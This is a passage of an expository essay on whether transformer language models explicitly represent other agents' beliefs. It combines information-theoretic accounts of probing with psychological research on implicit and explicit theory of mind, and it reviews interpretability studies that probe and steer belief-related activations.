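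Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result for transformers that generate text. If the weights start out random and training follows the usual procedure, then with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token. Coarse rounding can break this guarantee, but the researchers found no two prompts that shared a vector in billions of comparisons across six models. The vector at the end of a question about the cup therefore almost certainly determines the whole story, including what Anna thinks.

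To recover the story from such vectors, Nikolaou and colleagues use an algorithm that needs the vectors at every position in a layer. It works through the text from the beginning, trying one token after another until the network reproduces the recorded vector. They do not give an efficient method that uses only the last vector, which they leave to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise observes that the problem has a single correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently.

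Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They saw no difference, in terms of information, between a probe that finds grammar in the vectors and one that learns the task itself. But they acknowledged that researchers who prefer simple probes often care about how easy the information is to extract, and they urged the field to define this properly. Counting a probe's layers would not be enough, since a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is large enough.

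Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a definition. They start from a pile of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages may contain full information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them. For anyone else they may be useless until somebody does the deciphering. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of permitted readers. Each reader f takes a state R and assigns a probability to every possible value of z. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best reader in the family:

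H_V(z | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](z) that any reader f in V can approach

A reader that gave the correct answer a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and a reader that was certain of it has none. The usable information is the amount by which access to the state reduces the uncertainty:

I_V(R → z) = H_V(z | ∅) − H_V(z | R)

Here ∅ means the reader gets no state and must rely on how common each answer is. Every family must also allow its readers to ignore the state, so having the state never makes the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible reader, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and deciphering a message can create usable information.

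Kirsh's measure counts the work a reader does, while usable information fixes a limit on the reader and measures how much information the best reader within that limit can get. Comparing several families of readers, though, shows how complex a reader has to be, which is a reasonable substitute for the amount of work. For another substitute, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits how much data the reader can learn from. With very few examples, BERT's large vectors gave such a reader less information than it could get from the frequencies of the answers alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the same idea to training data and measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from it.

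### A worked example: is Anna wrong?

We can calculate the difference between these measures in a simple case. Let b be +1 if Anna believes the cup is blue and −1 if she believes it is red. Let c be +1 if the cup is blue and −1 if it is red. All four combinations are equally likely, and a linear reader can recover both b and c from the network's state. Anna's belief is false exactly when the product of b and c is −1.

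| Anna believes | The cup is | b | c | b × c | Her belief is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | blue | +1 | +1 | +1 | true |
| blue | red | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |
| red | blue | −1 | +1 | −1 | false |
| red | red | −1 | −1 | +1 | true |

The state determines whether her belief is false, so it carries one full bit of mutual information about it. Now let the family V contain only linear logistic readers. Such a reader computes a score and turns it into a probability that Anna is wrong:

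s = k₀ + k₁b + k₂c

p(false) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The reader needs high scores in the two cases where she is wrong and low scores in the two where she is right. But the weights k₁ and k₂ cancel out within each pair, whatever their values, so the average score is k₀ in both pairs. Raising the score for one of the false beliefs lowers it for the other by the same amount, and the second change adds more surprise than the first removes. The reader does best by setting all three numbers to zero, which gives every case a probability of one half. Its average surprise is then one bit, the same as without the state, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

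A reader with a small hidden layer can extract all the information. The sum b + c is 2 or −2 when belief and reality agree, and 0 when they differ. Two ReLU hidden units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, can compute the absolute value |b + c|. The reader can then use the score s = 10(1 − |b + c|), which is 10 when Anna is wrong and −10 when she is right. Its average surprise is less than 0.0001 bits, and replacing 10 with a larger number brings it as close to zero as we like, so the usable information for this family is one bit.

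With only one hidden unit, the reader can pick out a single case, such as the one in which both colours are blue. It can then assign a probability of 1 to Anna being right in that case, and two thirds to her being wrong in the others. This gives about 0.31 bits of usable information. The same state therefore provides 0 bits to a reader with no hidden units, about 0.31 to a reader with one, and 1 to a reader with two.

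This is a version of the XOR problem, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in 1969 as one that a single-layer network can't solve. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) points out that the usual solution with ReLU units may fail outside the range of its training examples. The reader above would go wrong if Anna's colour had the value 3 and the true colour −1. The signs differ, but the sum is 2, so it would classify her belief as true.

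Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran almost the same test. They placed two values of +1 or −1 at random in a vector of 64 numbers and trained probes to detect whether the values were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1 percent of the time, no better than chance. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of numbers in the vector, was always right.

If a later layer computes b × c and adds it to the residual stream in a separate direction, a linear reader can extract the product too. The information the reader can use about whether Anna is wrong then rises from zero to one bit, though the mutual information was one bit all along. In Kirsh's terms, her error is now more explicit, because the layer has already done the work of computing it.

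A network can pass the false-belief task without this extra step. It needs only b, c and a way of choosing between them to answer *blue* when asked about Anna's belief and *red* when asked about the cup. Success on the task is therefore not enough to support Wimmer and Perner's claim that understanding a wrong belief requires explicitly representing that it is wrong. A question such as "Is Anna mistaken?" would test that claim better, though the network might still compute the product only when asked.

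### Explicit for which reader?

The same content can be explicit for one reader but not for another, so the choice of reader needs justifying. One reason to use a linear reader is that the parts of a transformer begin by rescaling the residual stream and taking weighted sums of it. If a linear reader can extract some content, a later part of the network could extract it in a single operation. But a transformer layer can do more than take weighted sums, because it usually contains a hidden layer and its attention multiplies numbers from different positions together. A linear probe might therefore be completely unable to extract whether Anna is wrong, even though the network could compute it in one layer.

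Removing all limits on how the information is read doesn't solve the problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers match the network's states to the algorithm's steps, then intervene on a state and check whether the effect is what the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the matching can be as complex as one likes. They even achieved perfect scores with language models whose weights were still random. A successful intervention therefore doesn't make up for an unrestricted reader. They also found that simpler matchings were enough as training progressed, as one would expect if training makes the relevant information more explicit.

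Between these extremes, Lee and Kondor offer a principled series of probes. Two models that always give the same outputs may use different coordinates for their internal states, and a good family of probes shouldn't depend on that choice. They prove that the only suitable families of limited size consist of polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes have degree one, and a probe that can tell whether Anna is wrong needs degree two. Strictly speaking, their argument about coordinates applies only to the last layer, and they acknowledge that earlier layers may need other kinds of probes.

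They also tested readers on whether a subject and verb agree in number, which likewise depends on a product. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear reader scored between 0.73 and 0.76 on three language models. A reader that could use a single product scored between 0.90 and 0.96. A full quadratic reader, which can do everything the single-product reader can and more, reached only 0.82 to 0.87, because it fitted accidental features of its training examples. A family of readers that includes a smaller one always contains a reader at least as good, but limited data may not be enough to find it.

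Even linear readers differ in how much work they do. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines a small network in which a linear reader can extract both a simple feature and its XOR with another feature. The largest weight needed is 4 for the simple feature and about 13 for the XOR. Researchers often penalise large weights when they train a probe, and such a probe will tend to find the simple feature first. Limiting the size of the weights would therefore give a finer scale than asking whether some linear reader succeeds.

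It may also be that only the researcher has a suitable reader. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A classifier with the right background knowledge could pick out the jet streams in the simulated winds, but the simulation never uses one. Similarly, a language model may never use anything like the probe that extracts Anna's error from b and c. Representationalism requires a state that helps cause what the system does, so only readers inside the network matter for that view.

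Whether a probe can extract information also depends on how the researcher describes that information. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes did poorly at reading the colour of each piece from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, while probes with a hidden layer did much better. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when they looked for the current player's pieces and the opponent's, instead of black and white ones. The earlier result was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Whether a piece is black depends on whether it belongs to the current player and whether that player is black. Colour is again a product of two values, so a linear probe for it could fail even though both values were easy to read. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational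 Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation of this kind to produce its answers.

The same could happen with Anna's belief if a network stored the cup's true colour and whether she is right about it, instead of the colour she thinks it is. The colour she thinks it is would then be the product of the two stored values, and a linear reader would get zero usable bits about it. A researcher who has only probed for *blue* and *red* would do well to train a second probe, for agreement with the facts, before concluding that the network doesn't represent her belief.

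## What psychologists mean by implicit theory of mind

Psychologists distinguish implicit from explicit theory of mind, but they usually mean something different by these terms than Dennett and Kirsh do. In a dissertation, Zimmer defines explicit theory of mind as conscious reasoning about other people's mental states that a person can put into words. Implicit theory of mind is an early, automatic sensitivity to those states, which researchers infer from behaviour such as eye movements. A child who says that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard has explicit theory of mind, while a toddler who glances at the blue cupboard before Maxi gets there may have the implicit kind.

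This definition conflates whether the brain stores some content with whether the person can report it or reason with it, which Steiner treats as separate questions. Zimmer adds that in implicit theory of mind, a principle such as "if someone believes the chocolate is in a certain place, they will look there" guides a child's behaviour although the child doesn't mentally represent it. That would make the principle tacit in Dennett's sense. But a child might be unable to state a principle that her brain does store, so her inability to state it is not evidence that it is tacit.

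The psychologists' criterion is even less informative about language models. These models answer in words, and some write out their reasoning first, so nearly all their successes would count as explicit regardless of what the network stores.

### The word that nobody noticed

Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, discuss what happens when an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for a viewer to notice it. The viewer is then more likely than usual to mention butter when asked to name some milk products, but can't say which word was on the screen, though they do better when allowed to guess.

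"Butter" and "table" must leave the viewer in different states, and the difference must last long enough to affect the list of milk products. If later processes use the state left by "butter" to represent butter, it is explicit in Dennett's sense, even though the viewer doesn't know that the word appeared. A person can also report something that wasn't explicit beforehand, such as that Eeyore has ears, by deriving it rather than retrieving it from memory.

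### Which parts of a fact are explicit

Dienes and Perner explain the viewer's predicament by dividing knowledge of a fact into parts. They say a system represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. This is close to Steiner's definition, and they also require that the system can enter a different state when the fact doesn't hold or when the system takes no position on it. Anything else that must be true for the state to count as knowledge of the fact is implicit.

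*The Many Problems of Representation*, a later restatement, illustrates this with the dance honeybees use to direct one another to nectar. The dance changes with the nectar's direction and distance, so it makes both explicit. The dance also means that the thing at that location is nectar, but no part of it indicates this.

Applied to Anna, the account gives a series of increasingly explicit states:

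| Parts represented explicitly | Content of the state | What remains implicit |
|---|---|---|
| The property | "thinks the cup is blue" | who thinks so |
| Also the individual, and that she has the property | "Anna thinks the cup is blue" | that this is a fact, and true now |
| Also factuality and time | "It is a fact that Anna now thinks the cup is blue" | that anyone knows it |
| Also the attitude | "There is knowledge that Anna now thinks the cup is blue" | who has the knowledge |
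| Also the self | "I know that Anna now thinks the cup is blue" | none of these parts |

Dienes and Perner argue that each step requires the ones before it. To judge whether it is fact or fiction that Anna thinks the cup is blue, a system must be able to represent Anna, the property of thinking the cup is blue, and the connection between them. It must then take Anna's having this belief to be a fact before it can judge that it knows she has it.

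The viewer of the flashed word is at the first step. The state for *butter* is active, which is enough to bring the word to mind, but nothing represents the fact that "butter" appeared on the screen, which is what the experimenter directly asks about. A network could be in a similar position if it had a state for "thinks the cup is blue" that was not connected to Anna. It would complete the sentence about her correctly, but a story in which Ben thinks the cup is red would reveal the missing connection.

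The account also applies to the belief mark, which identifies *blue* as Anna's view rather than the fact. Dienes and Perner consider a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone. If her mind treated everything it stored as true, storing "this is a telephone" would make her believe it. One solution is to store the sentence separately, in a place that controls only pretend actions. This might be enough for play, but Dienes and Perner argue that the child wouldn't know what she was pretending. To know that, she must store the sentence with the things she knows and mark it as not a fact. A network might similarly store Anna's colour apart from the true one and use the right store for each question. The mark would then be implicit in how the network uses the two stores, and no state would represent that *blue* is only what Anna thinks.

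Conscious knowledge comes last in the series. Dienes and Perner hold that a person knows something consciously only if they can represent the content, the attitude and themselves as the one who has it. In practice, explicit factuality is often enough, because a person who can represent "it is a fact that Anna thinks so" can easily go on to represent "I know that Anna thinks so". Psychologists who insist on a verbal report are therefore testing for much more than Dennett's definition requires.

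### Children who look before they can tell

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner tested children on a version of the Maxi story and watched where they looked. Children between three and four and a half looked towards the place where the character wrongly believed the object to be, but more than half of them gave the wrong place when asked directly. Children under about two years and eleven months didn't look towards the right place either. *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) describes a similar study in which someone moves Sam's cheese while he sleeps. Three-year-olds looked at the old hiding place when the experimenter wondered aloud where Sam would look, but named the new one when she asked them.

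In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon studied fifteen-month-old infants. The infants saw an actor watch a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while the actor couldn't see it, and afterwards she reached into one of the boxes. Infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the watermelon was, as if that surprised them. When the actor had seen the move, they looked longer when she reached into the green box. Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that twenty-five-month-old children looked in advance to where an actor falsely believed a ball was. The ball had left the scene, so the children could not have been looking at its real location.

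These results suggested that infants follow other people's beliefs years before they can talk about them. But many later studies failed to reproduce them. Zimmer cites a review by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy, who found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones once they included unpublished work. In several of the failed replications, many participants did not even look ahead on the practice trials, where the actor's belief was true and they only had to understand what she wanted.

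The ManyBabies consortium therefore designed new films and began with an easier distinction, between an agent who knows where something is and one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In the films, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches all this or is away until the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds while an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer looks at.

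Adults did what the researchers expected. According to estimates in the full report, which is reprinted in Zimmer's dissertation, they spent about 58 percent of their exit-looking time on the exit near the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38 percent when it didn't. For toddlers the figures were about 56 and 66 percent, whereas tracking the bear's knowledge would have led them to look less at the mouse's exit when the bear couldn't know the mouse was there.

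Nobody has a good explanation for the reversal. The expected pattern was no more common in older toddlers, or in those who had looked ahead on the practice trials. Toddlers may have paid too little attention to what the bear could see, since adults glanced between the bear and the mouse about twice as often while the mouse changed boxes. But toddlers who glanced more often did no better. The two films also differed in how long the bear was away. The researchers had built them to match a later test of true and false beliefs, and acknowledged that a simpler film might have given toddlers a better chance.

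The result therefore doesn't prove that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance, but it weakens the case that even younger children track false beliefs. A smaller study, *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025), tested whether eighteen-month-olds' pupils widened more when an agent acted unexpectedly. It found evidence that they didn't, whether the agent's belief was true or false. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, add that larger samples can't settle what looking means, because an infant who looks longer at one event may be surprised, interested or confused, or may prefer it.

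The adult result is solid, but it isn't clear that the adults' knowledge was implicit. An adult who had consciously worked out what the bear knew could have looked in the same places. Eye movements can be recorded without asking people what they know, so they don't show whether people could have reported it.

### Tracking beliefs without representing them as beliefs

Apperly and Butterfill suggest that people have two systems for theory of mind, one fast and one flexible. They proposed this before most of the failed replications, to explain why infants seemed to succeed where three-year-olds failed. They argue that theory of mind has to be fast enough to use in a game or a fight and flexible enough for a jury to consider everything a defendant might have thought, and that these demands conflict.

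Apperly and Butterfill model their account on the psychology of number. Fourteen-month-old infants who see three objects go into a box will reach in three times, but if they see four go in, they tend to reach in only once. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, but fail when the two numbers are closer together. Adults who have no time to count show similar limits. They can judge numbers precisely up to three or four, but can only compare larger numbers roughly. Apperly and Butterfill call these "signature limits", because they show which system a person is using. People can overcome these limits by counting, which takes years to learn.

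Apperly and Butterfill propose that the fast system tracks registration, which is simpler than belief. Roughly, an agent registers an object at a location if she has encountered it there and hasn't since encountered it elsewhere. Someone with no concept of belief could predict that Maxi would go to the blue cupboard by keeping a record of where he has registered the object. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) argues that a person could track beliefs, within limits, without representing beliefs as such.

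Registration should also have signature limits, because it relates an agent to an object and a place but leaves out how the agent thinks of the object. Cognition and Culture's *Do we use different tools to mindread a defendant and a goalkeeper?* describes a test for such a limit, designed by Jason Low and Joseph Watts. A puppet that is blue on one side and red on the other goes into the right-hand box and then into the left-hand one. The participant knows there is only one puppet, but an agent who prefers blue things doesn't know this and may think there are two. A participant who tracked only where the agent last saw the object would expect her to search the left-hand box. To predict her search correctly, the participant has to consider what she takes the object to be, which should require the slower system.

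Anna's belief is about a colour, so a record of places would not be enough to predict what she will say. A similar record could link Anna, the cup and the colour she last saw on it. A network with this record could answer *blue* when asked what she thinks, but might fail if Anna had seen the cup twice and taken it for two different cups. It might also fail on questions that depend on how her belief relates to her other mental states. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) lists relationships between mental states among the things that registration can't capture. If representationalism requires a state with the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue", a record of her last encounter with the cup would not qualify, even if it were explicit and helped to cause the right answer.

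### What would count as attributing a belief?

Rakoczy asks two questions about what the infant results would show if they replicated. The first is whether the infant has a belief about the agent, rather than some simpler state. The second is whether that state attributes a belief to the agent, rather than something like registration. Nativists, who think theory of mind is largely innate, answer yes to both, sceptics answer no to both, and two-systems theorists answer "not quite". Nativists attribute three-year-olds' wrong answers to the demands of the test questions, such as having to set aside what the children themselves know.

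Part of the case for "not quite" is Rakoczy's argument that flexibility helps make something a belief. A person who believes that 80 milliseconds is very short can combine that belief with almost anything else they think and act on it in countless ways. The auditory system also represents time when it registers the delay before the voice begins in sounds such as "b" and "p", but a state that tracks an 80-millisecond delay is used only to recognise speech. Philosophers call such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. On this view, a neural state could exist in infancy and become a belief about someone's belief only later, once it had acquired the right connections with the rest of the mind.

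Nativists could reply that they have already explained the missing flexibility, since a child may have a belief but lack the words and self-control to use it. The two sides disagree about how widely a state must be available before it counts as attributing a belief, but both posit a stored state. For nativists, it is an attribution with the same content as an adult's, and for two-systems theorists, it is a registration.

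Even the sceptical explanation usually requires the infant to store something. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants might follow a rule such as "people look for objects where they last saw them". The rule could be built into how the infant's mind works, but to apply it to Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, the infant must remember that the actor last saw the watermelon in the green box. Psychologists who say that infants attribute beliefs to others without being able to report them therefore provide little support for saying the same of a system that has only a disposition to answer correctly.

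## Beliefs that can be read from a transformer's activations

To show that a network explicitly represents someone's belief, researchers must find an internal state that encodes that belief and show that the network uses it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, attempted both with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that newer models have since surpassed.

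### Noor's oat milk

Their stories came from BigToM, a set of test stories built from templates. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true, and whether Noor would think it was. Each probe used the activations of a single attention head, one of several units in each layer that compute attention in parallel.

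Many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted what Noor would think no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers did so with more than 80 percent accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar heads in a model that processes video.

The truth of the statement is easier to predict than Noor's view of it. The swap happens in both versions, so the true statement is always the one about almond milk, and a network could pick it out by matching words. Noor's view also depends on whether she saw the swap. Let t be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let v be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. She would accept the statement exactly when t × v is +1. The same kind of product determines whether Anna is wrong about the cup. A linear probe can't extract the product from a head that carries only t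 and v in separate directions, so the successful probes suggest that the network had already combined the two. In Kirsh's terms, those heads carry Noor's view of the statement more explicitly than the text does.

However, the probes decode, roughly, whether Noor would accept a statement that the researchers supplied. The network may have computed this only because the statement was there, so the result doesn't show that the network had recorded "Noor thinks it is oat milk" while processing the story.

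### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these states. They shifted the activations of the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model answered questions about a character's beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true, when it was false, and when the model had to get both versions of a story right.

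| Direction of the push | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| "The character accepts this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| "This is not true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| "The character accepts this, but it is not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Shifting activations along the direction for the character's view alone did not help, even though a probe could read her view from these heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about the facts masked it. The combined direction doubled the score on false beliefs. When reused for questions about what the character would do next, it raised the false-belief score from 30 to 40 percent.

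The push was the same for every story, so it can't have contained any particular belief, such as that the pitcher holds oat milk. It worked more like an instruction to answer from the character's point of view. In the terms used for Anna's cup, it acted on the belief mark and not on the attribution. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push may only have shifted a preference between the two possible answers. The false-belief score rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the true-belief score fell from 73 to 63 percent, and the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. Mistral improved on both versions, which is better evidence that the push helped the model distinguish belief from fact. Steele and colleagues later went further by changing the content of a character's belief about a colour.

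### Size and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to twelve models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, this time reading the residual stream. Probes for whether the statement was true came close to 100 percent accuracy and reached 95 percent even in the smallest model, as one would expect if matching words is enough. Probes for whether the character believed the statement did worse and needed the middle layers. They reached about 60 percent in Pythia-12B and about 80 percent in Llama-2-13B, which is of similar size but was trained on nearly seven times as much text. Further training as a chat assistant raised their accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 29 points.

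The larger probes had more than 16,000 parameters, so they might have memorised their examples. To check this, Bortoletto and colleagues trained some probes on shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. The researchers also limited probes to the few directions in which the activations varied most, and these probes kept most of their accuracy.

Small changes to the prompt were more damaging. Adding ten random tokens before the statement made the character's view harder to read, as did adding an irrelevant second statement. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story also lowered accuracy, although it should have removed an ambiguity. Only the fourth change, spelling out the character's initial belief, helped. The truth of the statement remained readable throughout, with accuracy of around 95 percent or better.

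At least for these models, the results fit better with the network computing an answer at the last token, from whatever the prompt contains, than with it storing a lasting record of what Noor thinks. Ten meaningless tokens should have made little difference to a lasting record, but they could easily have a larger effect on an answer computed at the last token.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, using the average difference between activations for desired and undesired answers. On the hardest questions, which ask the model to infer a character's belief from the character's actions alone, Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right in 31 percent of stories without steering and 87 percent with it. But because the difference is averaged over many stories, it again leaves out what any one character believes.

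### Two automata and a transformer

Nobody can calculate exactly what an ideal reader would infer at each word of a story. In November 2026, David Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this problem in *Beliefs in feedback* by training small transformers on artificial agents with known rules.

Each agent is an automaton with a few hidden states. At every step it receives a symbol, emits a symbol and may change state, all with fixed probabilities. In the main experiment, one agent has three states and three output symbols, and the other has two of each. Each agent's output is the other's next input. The transformer receives only the symbols, as a sequence of pairs, and learns to predict the next pair.

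To predict well, an observer has to estimate which state each agent is in. Consider a simpler automaton with two states, A and B. It emits 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with no idea gives each state a probability of 0.5. If the automaton then emits a 1, the probability that it was in A when it did so is

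(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

It may have switched since, so the probability that it is in A now is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The observer should therefore expect another 1 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. Ehrlich and colleagues call the pair of probabilities (0.74, 0.26) a belief state. Plotting every belief state the observer could reach gives a characteristic shape, sometimes a fractal. Researchers call this shape the belief-state geometry and look for a copy of it in the network's activations.

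Ehrlich and colleagues calculated the ideal belief state about each agent at every step, and fitted linear probes to predict it from the residual stream after the last layer. They tested the probes on held-out sequences using R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. By the end of training, R² was at least 0.992 for both agents.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because in a version of the experiment with the agents' roles swapped, probes reached at least 0.83 even before training, when the network's weights were random. The sequences were only eight steps long, and even a random network preserves much of the information in its input. The effect of training is clearer from the probes' remaining error, which fell by a factor of 40 to 280.

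The researchers then tested whether the network used what the probes had found:

1. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the residual stream from the two belief states. This gives each agent its own set of directions, a subspace.
2. They took the belief state about one agent from a different, randomly chosen sequence.
3. They replaced the old belief state with the new one by changing the residual stream along that agent's directions only.
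4. They compared the network's prediction with the ideal prediction for an observer who had changed their mind about that agent and not about the other.

The measure of success is the share of the gap that the edit closes:

gap closed = 1 − D(edited prediction, target) / D(original prediction, target)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. An edit with no effect scores 0, and one that produces exactly the target scores 1. The edits scored about 0.98. When the researchers moved a belief state only halfway towards the new one, the network's prediction was 16 to 56 times closer to the ideal prediction for the halfway state than to the prediction for either end. The network had therefore learned how predictions depend on the probabilities, rather than just switching between memorised cases.

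### Why separate records save space

The network could have kept a single record of both agents, with a probability for every combination of their states. Two agents with three states each have nine combinations, but the record would need only eight numbers, because the probabilities add up to one. Separate records need two numbers per agent, or four in all. They hold the same information as the single record as long as the agents start out independent and the observer sees every symbol they exchange. In that case, if one agent is in state A with probability 0.7 and the other is in state B with probability 0.6, the probability of that combination is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

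The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. Ehrlich and colleagues also arranged agents in a ring, where each passes its symbols to the next, as in the game of telephone. An observer has to track nine possibilities for each agent, because the agent can be in any of three hidden states and about to pass on any of three symbols.

| Agents | Numbers needed for separate records | Numbers needed for one joint record |
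|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

These are upper limits, and a network can approximate either kind of record with fewer numbers. Capturing 95 percent of the variation in the joint record takes 19 dimensions for three agents and 52 for four. The residual stream had 120 dimensions, so there was room for both, but the trained networks used only about as many as separate records would need.

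Separate records are no longer enough when some symbols are hidden. For a pair of agents with five states each, hiding one agent's output raised the number of dimensions in the ideal belief state from 8 to about 22. The trained networks also needed more dimensions, about 27 on average instead of 16.

The same can happen in a story where Anna is watching the cup and we don't know whether Ben has repainted it red. Either the cup is red and she thinks so, or it is blue and she thinks so. If these are equally likely, a network that recorded the cup's color and Anna's belief entirely separately would give a 50 percent chance that the cup is red and a 50 percent chance that she thinks it is blue. Multiplying these gives a 25 percent chance that the cup is red and she thinks it is blue, which is impossible because she is watching it.

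### The same geometry in ordinary language models

Ehrlich's transformers had trained only on these agents. In September 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues reported similar geometry in six general-purpose language models with up to 9 billion parameters, without training them (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*). They prompted each model with 20,000 letters, each F, Q or V, generated by an automaton that takes no input. They designed thirty of the forty automata for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen those before.

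The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on activations from the last 5,000 letters recovered the ideal belief state with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. Probes for shuffled or random belief states failed almost completely.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the probes were only detecting the model's prediction of the next letter. In three of their four families of automata, a belief state contains more than that prediction because it also bears on later letters, and the activations carried information about the belief state beyond the prediction. In the fourth family, Mess3, the belief state and the prediction are equivalent, and the activations carried nothing extra.

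This comparison addresses a limitation of the earlier experiment. Ehrlich's three-state agent is a version of Mess3, and the edits were made after the last layer, where the network does little more than turn the vector into a prediction. Closing 98 percent of the gap there does little to show whether the vector records the agent's state or what the agent will do next. The general-purpose models seem to have recorded both. Interventions suggest that they also used the belief state. Predictions stayed about as good when the correct belief state was placed in the relevant subspace, but became much worse when an unrelated one was substituted.

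### Whose beliefs are these?

The "beliefs" in these two studies differ from Anna's. A belief state is a set of probabilities that the network assigns to an agent's hidden states. The agents are automata and have no beliefs. Their states aren't about anything, so only the network's estimate of those states can be wrong. Similarly, a forecaster who is 74 percent sure that a storm is forming has a belief about the atmosphere but doesn't think the atmosphere has beliefs.

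The two senses would be closer together for an automaton whose hidden state records the last colour it received from a cup, and keeps that record when someone repaints the cup out of its sight. A network might assign 95 percent probability to the automaton being in its *blue* state while also representing the cup as red. It would then have a separate state for what the agent has registered, and could use it to predict the agent's mistakes. Psychologists disagree about whether this kind of tracking in infants amounts to attributing a belief, and the same question would apply to the network. Neither study includes such an agent.

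The stories about Noor come closer to false belief, but they provide weaker causal evidence. The table shows how well the findings meet Dennett's requirement that the system can read the state and Kirsh's requirement that reading it takes little work.

| Study | Content of the state | Does the network read it? (Dennett) | Is it easy to extract? (Kirsh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Whether a character would accept a given statement | Partly: steering changed answers, but not by altering a particular belief | Yes, in some heads in the middle layers |
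| Bortoletto and colleagues | The same | Partly, for the same reason | Yes in the better models, but it depends on the wording |
| *Beliefs in feedback* | Probabilities for each agent's hidden state | Yes, for most pairs of agents | Yes, for a linear reader after the last layer |
| Balcells and colleagues | Probabilities for an automaton's hidden state | Yes, according to the interventions | Yes, for a linear reader, after thousands of letters |

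None of these studies found a state with the content "Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk" and then edited that state to specify a different milk. A representationalist can take the studies as proof that transformers build readable states about other agents and use them. That makes it more plausible that transformers explicitly attribute beliefs, but the studies do not yet show an example of this.

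### Content that can be decoded and content that is used

Sceptics object that a probe may extract content that the network never uses. Ehrlich and colleagues found that even in networks that do use the content, the directions found by probes sometimes tracked the belief state but had little effect on the output. Their edits to the activations succeeded when made along the directions in which the residual stream actually changes with the belief state. The two sets of directions were almost at right angles, with an average overlap of 0.05.

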